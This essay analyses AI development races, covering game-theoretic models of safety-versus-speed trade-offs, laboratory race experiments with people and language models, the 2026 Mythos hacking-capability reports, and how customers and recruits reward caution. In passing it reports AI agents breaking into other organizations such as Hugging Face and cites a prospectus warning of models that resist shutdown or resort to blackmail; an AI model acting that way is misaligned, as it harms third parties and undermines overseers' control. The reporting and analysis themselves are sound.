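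"Winner-take-all" overstates how the AI business works in 2026, when several companies sell models of similar quality and undercut one another's prices. The term may become more accurate if AI's ability to improve itself lets a small lead grow into a permanent one. A report that AI is speeding up AI research could therefore both make the danger more believable and push the companies closer to Tan's assumptions.

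Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the problem comes from the prize. Gan models three companies racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. All three companies know how large the danger is, but they race anyway because each counts only its own share of the damage and wants to be early.

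| What changes | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| Each company counts all the hazard it creates | 33% |
| Being early no longer helps to win the prize | 12% |
| One speed limit, chosen for the companies' joint benefit, binds all three | 6% |

Removing the prize for speed slows the companies more than making them take full account of the danger they create. However, Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the model reproduce the assumed speed of the race, so the table isn't evidence that real competition is this strong. The result also depends on the starting risk. The contest explains an average of 65% of the gap between racing and the common speed limit when that risk is 75%, but 44% when it is 25%.

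It also matters whether stopping removes the danger. In the main version of *Racing to Ruin*, it does, and a higher hazard always shortens the race. Fudenberg and Koh then consider a danger that remains for good once somebody has built the technology. A firm now stops only when the growth in profit from further development falls below

*λ′* / (*r* + *λ*)

where *λ* is the danger that already exists and *λ′* is how fast further development adds to it. Suppose *λ′* is 0.05, *r* is 0.1 and further development raises profit at a rate of 0.2. If the existing hazard is 0.1, the expression equals 0.25 and the firm stops. If the existing hazard is 0.4, it equals 0.1 and the firm continues. A firm that is likely to be ruined anyway has little left to lose.

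Two equally alarming findings in risk reports can therefore have opposite effects. Evidence that the next generation of models would be much more dangerous gives companies a stronger reason to stop than evidence that the danger is already here and nobody can undo it.

### The savior's trap

So far, both players have had the same opinion of each other's safety. Tan also considers a player who thinks its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. Being first now has an extra benefit, which is to prevent the rival from deploying something worse. With *π* for each player's chance of a safe system, the benefit is worth

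*D* × (*π*(self) − *π*(rival))

Suppose a company thinks its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 75%. With the earlier numbers, the extra benefit is 100 × 0.05 = 5, and the value of AGI at which the company will deploy falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If a report doubles the estimated harm from a disaster to 200, the extra benefit rises to 10 and the company will deploy however little AGI is worth, so the companies most worried about disaster are in the greatest hurry to deploy. Tan calls this the savior's trap, and finds the same reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Musk and Altman.

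A company that thinks its own system is safer than its rivals' can take that as a reason to hurry. This reasoning is a trap because every company can use it. If two companies both do, they both hurry, even though at least one of them is wrong about whose system is safer.

The trap depends on each company believing that its rival will go ahead if nobody beats it. If both companies kept to the safety threshold, there would be no unsafe deployment to prevent, and a company's high opinion of itself would not matter. A risk report is most likely to set off the trap when it seems to be about one careless company. That is a good argument for Amodei's advice that every developer should treat the Hugging Face attack as if its own models had done it. A report that lowers a company's confidence in its own safety as much as its confidence in its rival's leaves the gap between them unchanged.

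### When only one firm believes the report

Rivals may well disagree about the danger. In a survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)? (2025)*, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that people generally overstate these risks. Safety researchers were much less likely than the other experts to call them overstated. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that even people trying to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe.

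The worked example can be extended to firms that disagree about the danger, although Fudenberg and Koh's results assume that they agree. Suppose a report convinces firm A that the hazard is 0.15, while firm B still thinks it is 0.05. B values racing at 10 and pacing at 6.67, so it races whatever A does. By A's estimate, pacing while B races is worth 2.5 and racing alongside B is worth 5, so A races too. Here, a report that convinces only one of two level firms slows neither, and an outsider who saw only their conduct might conclude that A didn't believe the report.

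A believer that is ahead can do a little more. If A thinks the hazard is above 0.20 and has a lead that would take three months to build at full speed, it can slow to the speed of safety and hold the frontier to that speed until B catches up. B closes the gap at a speed of 0.5, so this takes six months. B then passes the threshold and the danger returns. A believer that is behind can't reduce the danger, because it doesn't set the frontier. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which models states, also finds conditions in which a leader pauses while the state behind it races.

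Acting alone looks more promising in Gan's model, because every company's research adds to the danger there, whether or not the company is in front. If one of the three companies cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the reduction in risk that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. If the prize were smaller, the rivals could instead respond to a modest slowdown by speeding up.

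Which model is closer to the truth depends on which AI systems can cause a disaster. If only the most advanced one can, a single company behind the leader does not reduce the risk by slowing down. If any system near the frontier can, each company that slows down removes part of the risk. The break-ins of 2026 involved systems from both OpenAI and Anthropic, which fits the second possibility better.

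A company also has to guess whether its rival believes the report. *Racing to Ruin* includes a type of rival that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh call this type "crazy," but a company that thinks the danger is imaginary would act the same way. Each firm knows only the probability that its rival is willing to stop if the firm itself stops.

In the paper's numerical example, the danger is extreme. With time in years, the chance of disaster during a year of racing is 63%. If news that one firm has stopped takes two years on average to reach the other, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give these results:

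| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Both firms always race until disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Willing firms may stop together at once, or race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | Two willing firms are increasingly likely to stop |

If each firm thinks there is an even chance that the other is willing to stop, the probability that two willing firms never stop is at most about 4%. Very little trust is enough at this hazard of 1 a year because the danger is so great. At a hazard of 0.6 a year, or a 45% chance of disaster in a year of racing, the same formulas require trust of about 38% before the firms can stop at all. Two firms can therefore cooperate with less trust when both believe the danger is greater.

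A company that thinks the danger is imaginary still gains if its rivals slow down, and publicly agreeing with them about the risk may encourage them to do so. Companies therefore have a reason to say they believe risk reports whether or not they do. For this reason, the endorsements that followed Amodei's essay in September 2026 should have raised trust between the companies only slightly, and less than a postponed training run would.

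## When news of a rival's capability makes others hurry

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm knows exactly how far the other has progressed, so a risk report can change only their beliefs about the danger. In reality, rivals also learn from test results what a developer has achieved. Whether this knowledge makes a race more dangerous depends mostly on how close the rivals are and how much a small lead is worth.

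### What a test result gives away

A dangerous-capability result mainly shows that the capability is possible. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Developers deciding whether to pursue the same ability then knew it was possible.

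A published result can also hint at how a capability was achieved, and knowing the method can save rivals a lot of time. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites an estimate that spying probably sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. A published test reveals much less than spying would, but it may still show rivals what tools the model had.

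A reported capability shows roughly how far ahead its developer is. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking ability. Any rival could compare that estimate with its own unreleased models.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how knowing about rivals' capabilities affects a race. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability *c* is a random number between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

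The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival builds working AI, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster. A high *μ* means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every team's capability. Suppose there are two teams, with *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, and the leader's capability is 1 while its rival's is 0.8.

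If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose complete safety. If each knows only its own capability, in equilibrium each sets its safety at half its capability. The leader therefore chooses 0.5 and wins, with a 50% chance of disaster.

If everyone knows everything, a safety level of 0.5 would no longer protect the leader. Its score would be 0.5, and the rival could beat that by choosing a safety level just below 0.3. The rival would do so, because a 30% chance of success is better than losing, which is worth nothing at this enmity. In general, overtaking a leader with safety *s* and a capability lead of *Δ* leaves the rival with a success chance of just under *s* − *Δ*, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The rival therefore stops trying to overtake only when

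*s* ≤ *Δ* / *e*

The lead here is 0.2, so the leader cuts its safety to 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. The table also shows what happens if the rival's capability is only 0.2, and the average over all possible pairs of teams.

| What the teams know | Disaster, rival at 0.8 | Disaster, rival at 0.2 | Average over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 50% | 50% | 33% |
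| Everyone's | 80% | 20% | 42% |

Public knowledge makes a close race much more dangerous and a lopsided one safer. In this example it raises the risk on average, but that result depends on the enmity between teams and on *μ*. With two teams and an enmity of 1, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge when *μ* is above 1, and equally risky below that. With an enmity of 0.5, by the formulas, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until *μ* reaches about 1.67. Complete ignorance is never riskier than public or private knowledge.

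Public knowledge raises the risk by a larger proportion when skill matters a great deal. At *μ* = 4 and an enmity of 1, the average risk is 8% with private knowledge and 23% with public knowledge. A careless team wins under private knowledge only if every team has low capability, which becomes very unlikely, but under public knowledge it can win whenever the top two teams are close in capability.

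The number of teams matters too. With five teams instead of two and the original values, the average risk is 60% under ignorance and 67% with either private or public knowledge. Keeping results secret would therefore barely change the average risk in this race, because the teams cut safety heavily anyway.

Enmity is easier to change than skill. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, used the same model to study a pledge that the winner would give away part of its profits. If the winner gave half the prize to causes that both teams value as highly as their own profits, enmity would fall from 1 to 0.5. A team leading by 0.2 would then choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

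Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to the condition of complete ignorance, because organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers now learn a good deal about their own position from every model they train, and about other developers' positions from test results.

### When luck matters

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager mention in a plain-language summary of their paper that the Soviets discovered graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor before Enrico Fermi used it in the United States, but did not apply the discovery to their own program.

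Their model keeps the choice between speed and safety but gives the team with the lower score some chance of winning. If one team's score is higher by *g*, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m·g*))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows it approaches the 2013 model.

This changes how much safety two rivals choose when they learn that they are exactly level. The model's payoffs imply that each chooses a safety level of 2/(*m·e*), or complete safety if that number is above 1. The table uses an enmity of 1.

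| Decisiveness *m* | Chance of winning if only one team cuts its safety by 0.1 | Safety both teams choose | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 1 | 0% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.33 | 67% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.2 | 80% |

At a decisiveness of 2, cutting corners improves a team's chances of winning too little to justify the danger, so even perfectly matched rivals take full care. At 10, they race almost as recklessly as in the original model.

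Emery-Xu and colleagues also average the risk over all pairs of states, with *μ* = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9. In this average, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when the decisiveness of the race, *m*, is above about 6. In less decisive races, the risk is lower when rivals know each other's capabilities.

Not knowing a rival's capability is also dangerous. A team that knows only that its own capability is low cuts safety because it assumes its rival is probably ahead. In a race where luck matters, it might not need to hurry so much if it learned that the rival was equally weak. If it learned that the rival was far ahead, it might see that hurrying was pointless. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which presents a related model of competition between states, finds that a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader.

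If the loser's system can cause a disaster too, both sides take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. This version of the race seems closer to actual AI competition, since both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems broke into other organizations in 2026.

A risk report may itself make a race more decisive, meaning that extra spending does more to determine who wins. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and nobody could say how much extra money would help. By 1942 the United States and Britain were much more certain, and American spending rose sharply. A test result showing that a capability is within reach can have a similar effect, because it turns an open research question into an engineering problem. However, an AI developer that comes second can still sell its models, which lowers enmity between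 rivals.

### Missiles and satellites

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War history. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed in October 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages." The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and expected it to have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The United States hurried to build its own, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviets had four.

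On one interpretation, private information caused this race, and the United States might not have hurried if the Soviet Union had shown what it really had. Einstein's regret fits the same pattern. He later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

However, mistaken belief can explain only part of the missile buildup. The United States kept building after it discovered that it was ahead, going from 40 missiles in 1961 to more than 1,000 by 1965.

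The launch of Sputnik, also in October 1957, is their example of public knowledge starting a race between close rivals. The United States had known about the Soviet satellite program but underestimated it, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. After the launch, the United States treated its own program as urgent, and the first American satellite reached orbit in January 1958. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons without provoking a race.

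These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but the cases were chosen to fit the model. The missile case shows that a claim about capability does not have to be true to make a rival hurry. Developers that exaggerate an AI model's abilities to look impressive could start the same kind of race as those that report them accurately.

### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online to play a race for money, and 340 finished. Each participant ran a company that competed against another participant's. In every round, both chose between a Safe move, which moved their company forward 1 step, and an Unsafe one, which moved it forward 1.5 steps.

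Players also earned more immediately by choosing Unsafe: 2.4 units instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

At the end of the game, a winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk, and a loser faced none.

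To see the temptation, take a race of nine rounds with the 90% maximum:

- If both players always choose Safe, each gets 59 units.
- If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step, faces a 10% risk and can expect about 99 units.
- If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 7.

After the first round, players chose Unsafe about 64% of the time in the 10% version and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% versions. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they detected no difference. A player's willingness to gamble, measured before the race, did not predict unsafe choices.

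The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rival's last move. In the fullest analysis, the odds that a player who had just been Safe would switch to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been Unsafe. A player otherwise equally likely to choose either would then have a 65% chance of choosing Unsafe.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to 57%. This result was barely significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.048), and was not significant when the analysis left out the player's first move (*p* = 0.113).

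The pattern also reversed among players who had just chosen Unsafe. They were somewhat more likely to choose it again if they were ahead. A simpler analysis that pooled all these situations did not find that players took more risk when they were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han found both the response to rivals and the effect of position in exploratory analyses, which they ran after their original predictions had failed. The results would be better summarized as players copying a rival's unsafe move than as players taking risks because they were behind.

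A lead of half a step was enough to win the whole prize in this race, and both players could see each other's progress throughout. The models predict the most trouble under these conditions. But no group played without seeing its rival's progress, so the experiment cannot show whether publishing capabilities makes people less careful.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, seven models chose Unsafe between 17% and 83% of the time, compared with 56% for people. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54%, but its sequences of moves differed from most people's.

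The models responded differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position. Telling a model that it was running a company for a risk-loving executive rather than a cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, so the wording of the instructions often mattered more than the state of the race.

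Such players may also not understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time. More capable models might do better, but these results are a poor guide to how company leaders would behave.

### From games to companies

The human experiment is a better guide, though it still differs greatly from a real race. Its participants played for a few pounds over a few minutes, and each risked only their own money. A frontier developer has to consider customers, regulators and its own staff, and much of the harm from an accident would fall on outsiders. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that real races also have many competitors with uncertain capabilities.

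Another difference matters more for risk reports: players in the experiment saw directly whether their rival had been careful, and they responded to this most. A capability result usually shows how advanced a developer is, but not whether it cut corners. An incident account is closer to what players saw and copied, because it can reveal that a competitor was careless.

The Hugging Face break-in was such an account, but the mixed responses of OpenAI's rivals don't look like simple copying. One reason may be that they also learned something about the danger from the break-in. Players in the laboratory experiment knew the exact risk from the start, so they could learn nothing new about it from a rival's move.

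Copying can also favor safety. A player was more likely to choose Safe after a rival had done so. If companies behave similarly, reporting a powerful capability together with visible precautions may provoke less recklessness than reporting the capability alone.

### How quickly rivals matched Mythos

Mythos is the best real case so far, because Anthropic described its abilities before most people could use it. Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, and OpenAI responded publicly the following Tuesday by unveiling a version of its own model for defending against hackers, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber After Anthropic Debuts AI Model Mythos*. Semafor's *OpenAI unveils a rival to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) presented OpenAI's model as a direct competitor. Both companies limited who could use their models.

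But OpenAI had started much of this work earlier. heise online's *After Anthropic Mythos* notes that the access program for GPT-5.4-Cyber began in February. OpenAI says in a statement quoted by Cyber Daily that it had been training models for safety in cybersecurity since GPT-5.2. The announcement of Mythos may have influenced when and how OpenAI presented its model, but only OpenAI's plans from before April 7 could show whether the company brought the release forward.

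On April 30, 23 days after the announcement, AISI said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better at the task. The Council on Foreign Relations had described OpenAI as reportedly about six months behind.

Twenty-three days is too short to plan, train and test a frontier model, so the Mythos report almost certainly did not cause GPT-5.5's abilities. The two companies were developing similar systems at the same time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* supports this explanation. In February, before either result, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a developer six months behind could reach the leader's present level in six months without learning anything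 from the leader's reports.

Both models then did better than the trend. A newer version of Mythos finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, while GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10 in the same round of results. The newer Mythos also completed a harder simulation that no model had finished before. Anthropic may therefore have kept some of its lead, but the lead was evidently much smaller than the six to 18 months it had estimated.

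Chinese developers took longer, so the report had more time to influence them. According to OODA Loop, Anthropic's chief executive had suggested that Chinese or open-source developers might match Mythos within six to 12 months. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, first came close in finding software flaws. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored about 39% in an independent test of this skill, ahead of the 32–37% for Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The test did not include Mythos, and some of Z.ai's claims to have matched it lacked independent confirmation.

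A cyberattacker must find a flaw and then write code that exploits it. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, concluded that Mythos was a major advance in writing such code. By August, Z.ai was close in this skill too. In Z.ai's own comparison, its GLM-5.3 came behind only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of writing working attacks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026).

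Access to American products may explain more of this than the Mythos report does. Just Security notes that Chinese companies have repeatedly caught up within months, partly through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can't distill a model from a news story about it, and Anthropic had given only about 40 organizations access to Mythos itself. Fable 5 reached ordinary customers in June, two months before GLM-5.3, but the timing doesn't show whether Z.ai learned from it, from other American models or from its own research.

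The report could still have influenced what Chinese developers chose to work on. Axios found that they were adapting their models specifically for cybersecurity while some American companies slowed releases over security risks. Competitors can learn from a widely publicized success which skills are worth the effort, even if they don't learn how to build the model. However, customers who wanted better security tools would also have given Z.ai a reason to work on them, and the order of events fits either explanation.

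## How customers, recruits and investors reward or punish danger

A bank that learns that a new AI model can break into computers may refuse to buy it, or may want it before anyone else gets it, to find the holes in its own systems. If most buyers refuse, careless developers lose sales and competition pushes developers toward safety. If most want early access, a frightening report brings in customers and gives rivals a reason to build equally frightening models.

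### When customers catch careless developers

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modeled a race in which customers punish carelessness. In each round, two developers divide a market worth *b* in proportion to their speeds. A safe developer pays a cost *c* for precautions and works at speed 1, while an unsafe one skips the precautions and works at a higher speed *s*.

In each round, customers find out with probability *p* that an unsafe developer is unsafe. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, explain that customers then don't adopt its product, so it earns nothing in that round. A rival that they haven't caught gets the whole market. On average, a developer earns this much per round:

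| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | *b*/2 − *c* | (1 − *p*)·*b*/(*s* + 1) + *p·b* − *c* |
| **Developer is unsafe** | (1 − *p*)·*s·b*/(*s* + 1) | (1 − *p*²)·*b*/2 |

Han and colleagues use a market worth 4, a safety cost of 1 and an unsafe speed of 1.5. If customers never catch unsafe developers, the four payoffs match those that Fernández Domingos and Han paid players in their laboratory race. The next table shows what happens as the chance of exposure rises.

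| Chance of exposure | Safe, against a safe rival | Unsafe, against a safe rival | Safe, against an unsafe rival | Unsafe, against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 30% | 1 | 1.68 | 1.32 | 1.82 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.72 | 2.28 | 1.02 |

With these numbers, whatever its rival does, a developer earns more by being unsafe if the chance of exposure is below about 43%, and more by being safe if it is above about 58%. Between those values, it earns more by doing the opposite of its rival. Being safe earns more against an unsafe rival because the safe developer takes the whole market whenever customers find out that the other is unsafe.

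The full model also has a prize for finishing the race first and a chance that an unsafe developer suffers a setback and loses everything. In this evolutionary model, developers tend to copy whoever is earning more, so the more profitable conduct tends to spread. In a very long race, the prize hardly matters from round to round. By the paper's formulas, safe conduct then has the advantage when the chance of exposure is above about 49%, if setbacks never happen. If unsafe developers have a 30% chance of a setback, customers can be less watchful, and an exposure chance of 33% is enough.

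In a short race, customers have almost no influence. Suppose the prize is 10,000 and the race lasts 100 rounds. An unsafe developer that beats a safe one earns 150 per round from the prize and at most 2.4 from customers, so it would still race if customers caught it every time. Safe conduct spreads only if the chance of a setback is above

1 − 1/(3*s*)

or about 78% at a speed of 1.5. The chance of exposure doesn't appear in this condition at all. Between 33% and 78%, developers would all earn more if they were all safe, but unsafe conduct spreads anyway, and this range gets wider with more competitors. A report that AI will soon improve itself can make developers think that they are in a short race, and so weaken whatever discipline customers provide.

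To reward safety, customers also have to tell safe developers from unsafe ones. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer "could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry." Han and colleagues instead assume that a safe developer gains its exposed rival's customers. If one exposure stopped everyone's sales for that round, a safe developer facing an unsafe rival would earn 1.6(1 − *p*) − 1, where *p* is the chance that an unsafe developer is exposed. An unsafe developer facing the same rival would earn 2(1 − *p*)², which is more at every value of *p*.

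### What large companies do about AI risks

Big companies are probably the customers best able to investigate a developer, but many of them don't mention AI risks in public. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched annual reports and other documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. They found that 32% of the top 100 named no AI risk, and they estimate that 62% of the top 1,000 named none, plus or minus 8 percentage points.

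Companies that named risks mostly chose familiar ones, such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. They often mentioned weapons and cyberattacks, but almost none mentioned dangerous capabilities or developers racing at the expense of safety, although experts had rated both among the most severe risks. Even in industries that experts considered extremely vulnerable to a particular risk, most companies did not mention it.

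These figures cover only what companies disclose, and a company can reject a supplier without writing about it. Saeri and colleagues also collected most of the documents in January and February 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos and before the break-in at Hugging Face. Still, the exposure model depends on customers looking for carelessness and acting on it, and the documents contain little evidence that customers were looking for it.

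Companies kept adopting AI even as the year's most alarming reports came out. Census Bureau figures that Saeri and colleagues cite show that AI use among American companies with at least 250 employees rose from 33% in January to 42% in August, the period when those reports appeared. The reports may have slowed the growth or led buyers to choose a different supplier.

Mandatory disclosure can change how companies behave. After Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe, according to research that Saeri and colleagues describe. However, the safety of an AI model is much harder to measure than emissions.

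### The model most people could not buy

Developers have also announced that a product is too dangerous to sell, at least for now. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company released a small version first, citing the danger of misuse, and published the full model that November. Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2, according to Tech Trenches.

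In April 2026, Anthropic let only about 40 organizations use Mythos. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorized group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement. Ordinary customers had to wait until June for Fable 5.

OpenAI also restricted the cybersecurity model it unveiled a week later. This could count in favor of Anthropic's example, because a rival matched its caution as well as its capability. But limited access can also be a selling point. An organization that gets such a model early can repair its systems before attackers have the same tool, so its competitors will want early access too.

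Sales figures are a rough check on how customers reacted. July to September was the first full quarter with Fable 5 on sale, and during it OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic should have done very well if buyers took danger as proof of power. If they punished careless developers, OpenAI should have lost business to Anthropic, although Anthropic also disclosed break-ins of its own that quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz, writing on thezvi, calls this disappointing because Anthropic struggled compared with OpenAI and others.

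Mowshowitz's explanations are that customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, that there were problems with how Fable retained data, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. These have little to do with fear in either direction. One quarter is too short a period to be sure, since a good new model may have hidden any loss from the break-in. But most customers seem to have chosen based on how well the products worked.

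In an October post that Tech Trenches quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." This is plausible, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had nearly matched Mythos in the UK AI Security Institute's tests before Anthropic's customers got Fable 5.

Anthropic probably gave up less than four months by waiting, because any company needs some time to turn a newly trained model into a product. If that would normally have taken Anthropic two months, it gave up the other two. To work out the actual figure, outsiders would need to know its original release plan and whether it had enough computing power in February to serve everyone who wanted the model.

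### Warning or advertisement?

Critics say developers warn of danger because fear sells, since calling a model too dangerous for the public also advertises how good it is. Tech Trenches traces the habit from GPT-2 through Mythos to the essay of November 30. It also cites "When AI builds itself," a June 4 article co-written by Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark. Anthropic had confidentially filed for its stock listing three days earlier.

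The critic also suspects a second motive for the warnings, which is that they lead to rules that keep newcomers out. The law Amodei wants would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, and a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford inspections and waiting periods much more easily than one trying to catch up.

The timing of Anthropic's claims about the danger of Mythos is weak evidence that they were advertising, because the company launched products and raised money so often. The AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell Mythos, provides a better reply to the charge than Anthropic's own assurances. It confirmed that Mythos could do things in its tests that no earlier model had done, so Anthropic did not invent the danger. The claims could still be advertising, because true claims can promote a product very effectively.

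Anthropic's statements to investors provide a stronger reply. If the company used fear to raise money, the obvious place to do it would be its prospectus, which does look alarming at first glance. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts about 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, and calls them the wildest in history. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes warnings about models that resist shutdown or resort to blackmail.

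Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's I.P.O. filing closely, thinks the company played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He says it mentioned existential risk only briefly and tried to sound like a normal company. I.P.O. lawyers have good reason to list every possible disaster, since investors can sue over one that a company left out, so a long list of risks is weak evidence of either sincerity or salesmanship. The filing's emphasis is better evidence, because a company that thought talk of doom attracted investors would probably have emphasized it.

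Better evidence would come from actions that a developer that only wanted publicity would avoid, such as losing sales for longer than the publicity is worth, or publishing findings that make its product look unreliable rather than powerful. Anthropic's disclosures that its models broke into other organizations are closer to this kind of finding than the Mythos announcement was, although a break-in also shows skill. A developer could also commit in advance to publishing test results on fixed dates, so that it couldn't choose a convenient week.

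Private lobbying is another good test of whether a company means its warnings, because customers aren't the audience. In October, according to Tech Trenches, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously hurt. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly asked for an agency that could block models itself. Tech Trenches trusts the private proposal more. Anthropic may have changed its mind, or may have been promoting what it thought could pass, but a company that meant its warnings would probably ask for roughly the same thing in private and in public.

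### Recruits and the race to the top

Researchers choose employers much as customers choose products, but there are fewer researchers than customers. Amodei's race to the top depends heavily on researchers' choices. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

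He compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand. A company can respond without caring about safety, as long as it wants to keep good researchers, so the mechanism could work on rivals that warnings fail to persuade.

Amodei gives no figures, though, and names neither the practices nor the companies. He also hears mainly from people who accepted Anthropic's offer, and new employees have an obvious reason to tell their boss they joined on principle rather than for the pay. Candidates who chose a rival because it moved faster would not appear in his account. And "much more interested" could describe companies that only sent a polite email as well as companies that adopted a new policy.

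To measure the effect, an independent researcher could privately ask people who are still choosing between offers from several developers what matters to them, and then record which practices the losing companies adopt and when. If those companies adopted practices that candidates had mentioned sooner than ones nobody had mentioned, that would be good evidence for Amodei's claim. The researcher could also check whether companies copied the substance of a practice or just the parts that candidates can see from outside.

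The clearest recent case of matching doesn't fit his account very well. OpenAI accepted embedded evaluators within hours of his September essay, before any candidate could have turned down a job over the issue, so publicity is a more likely cause than recruitment. Companies might also match each other in weakening their commitments, as GovAI feared when Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development.

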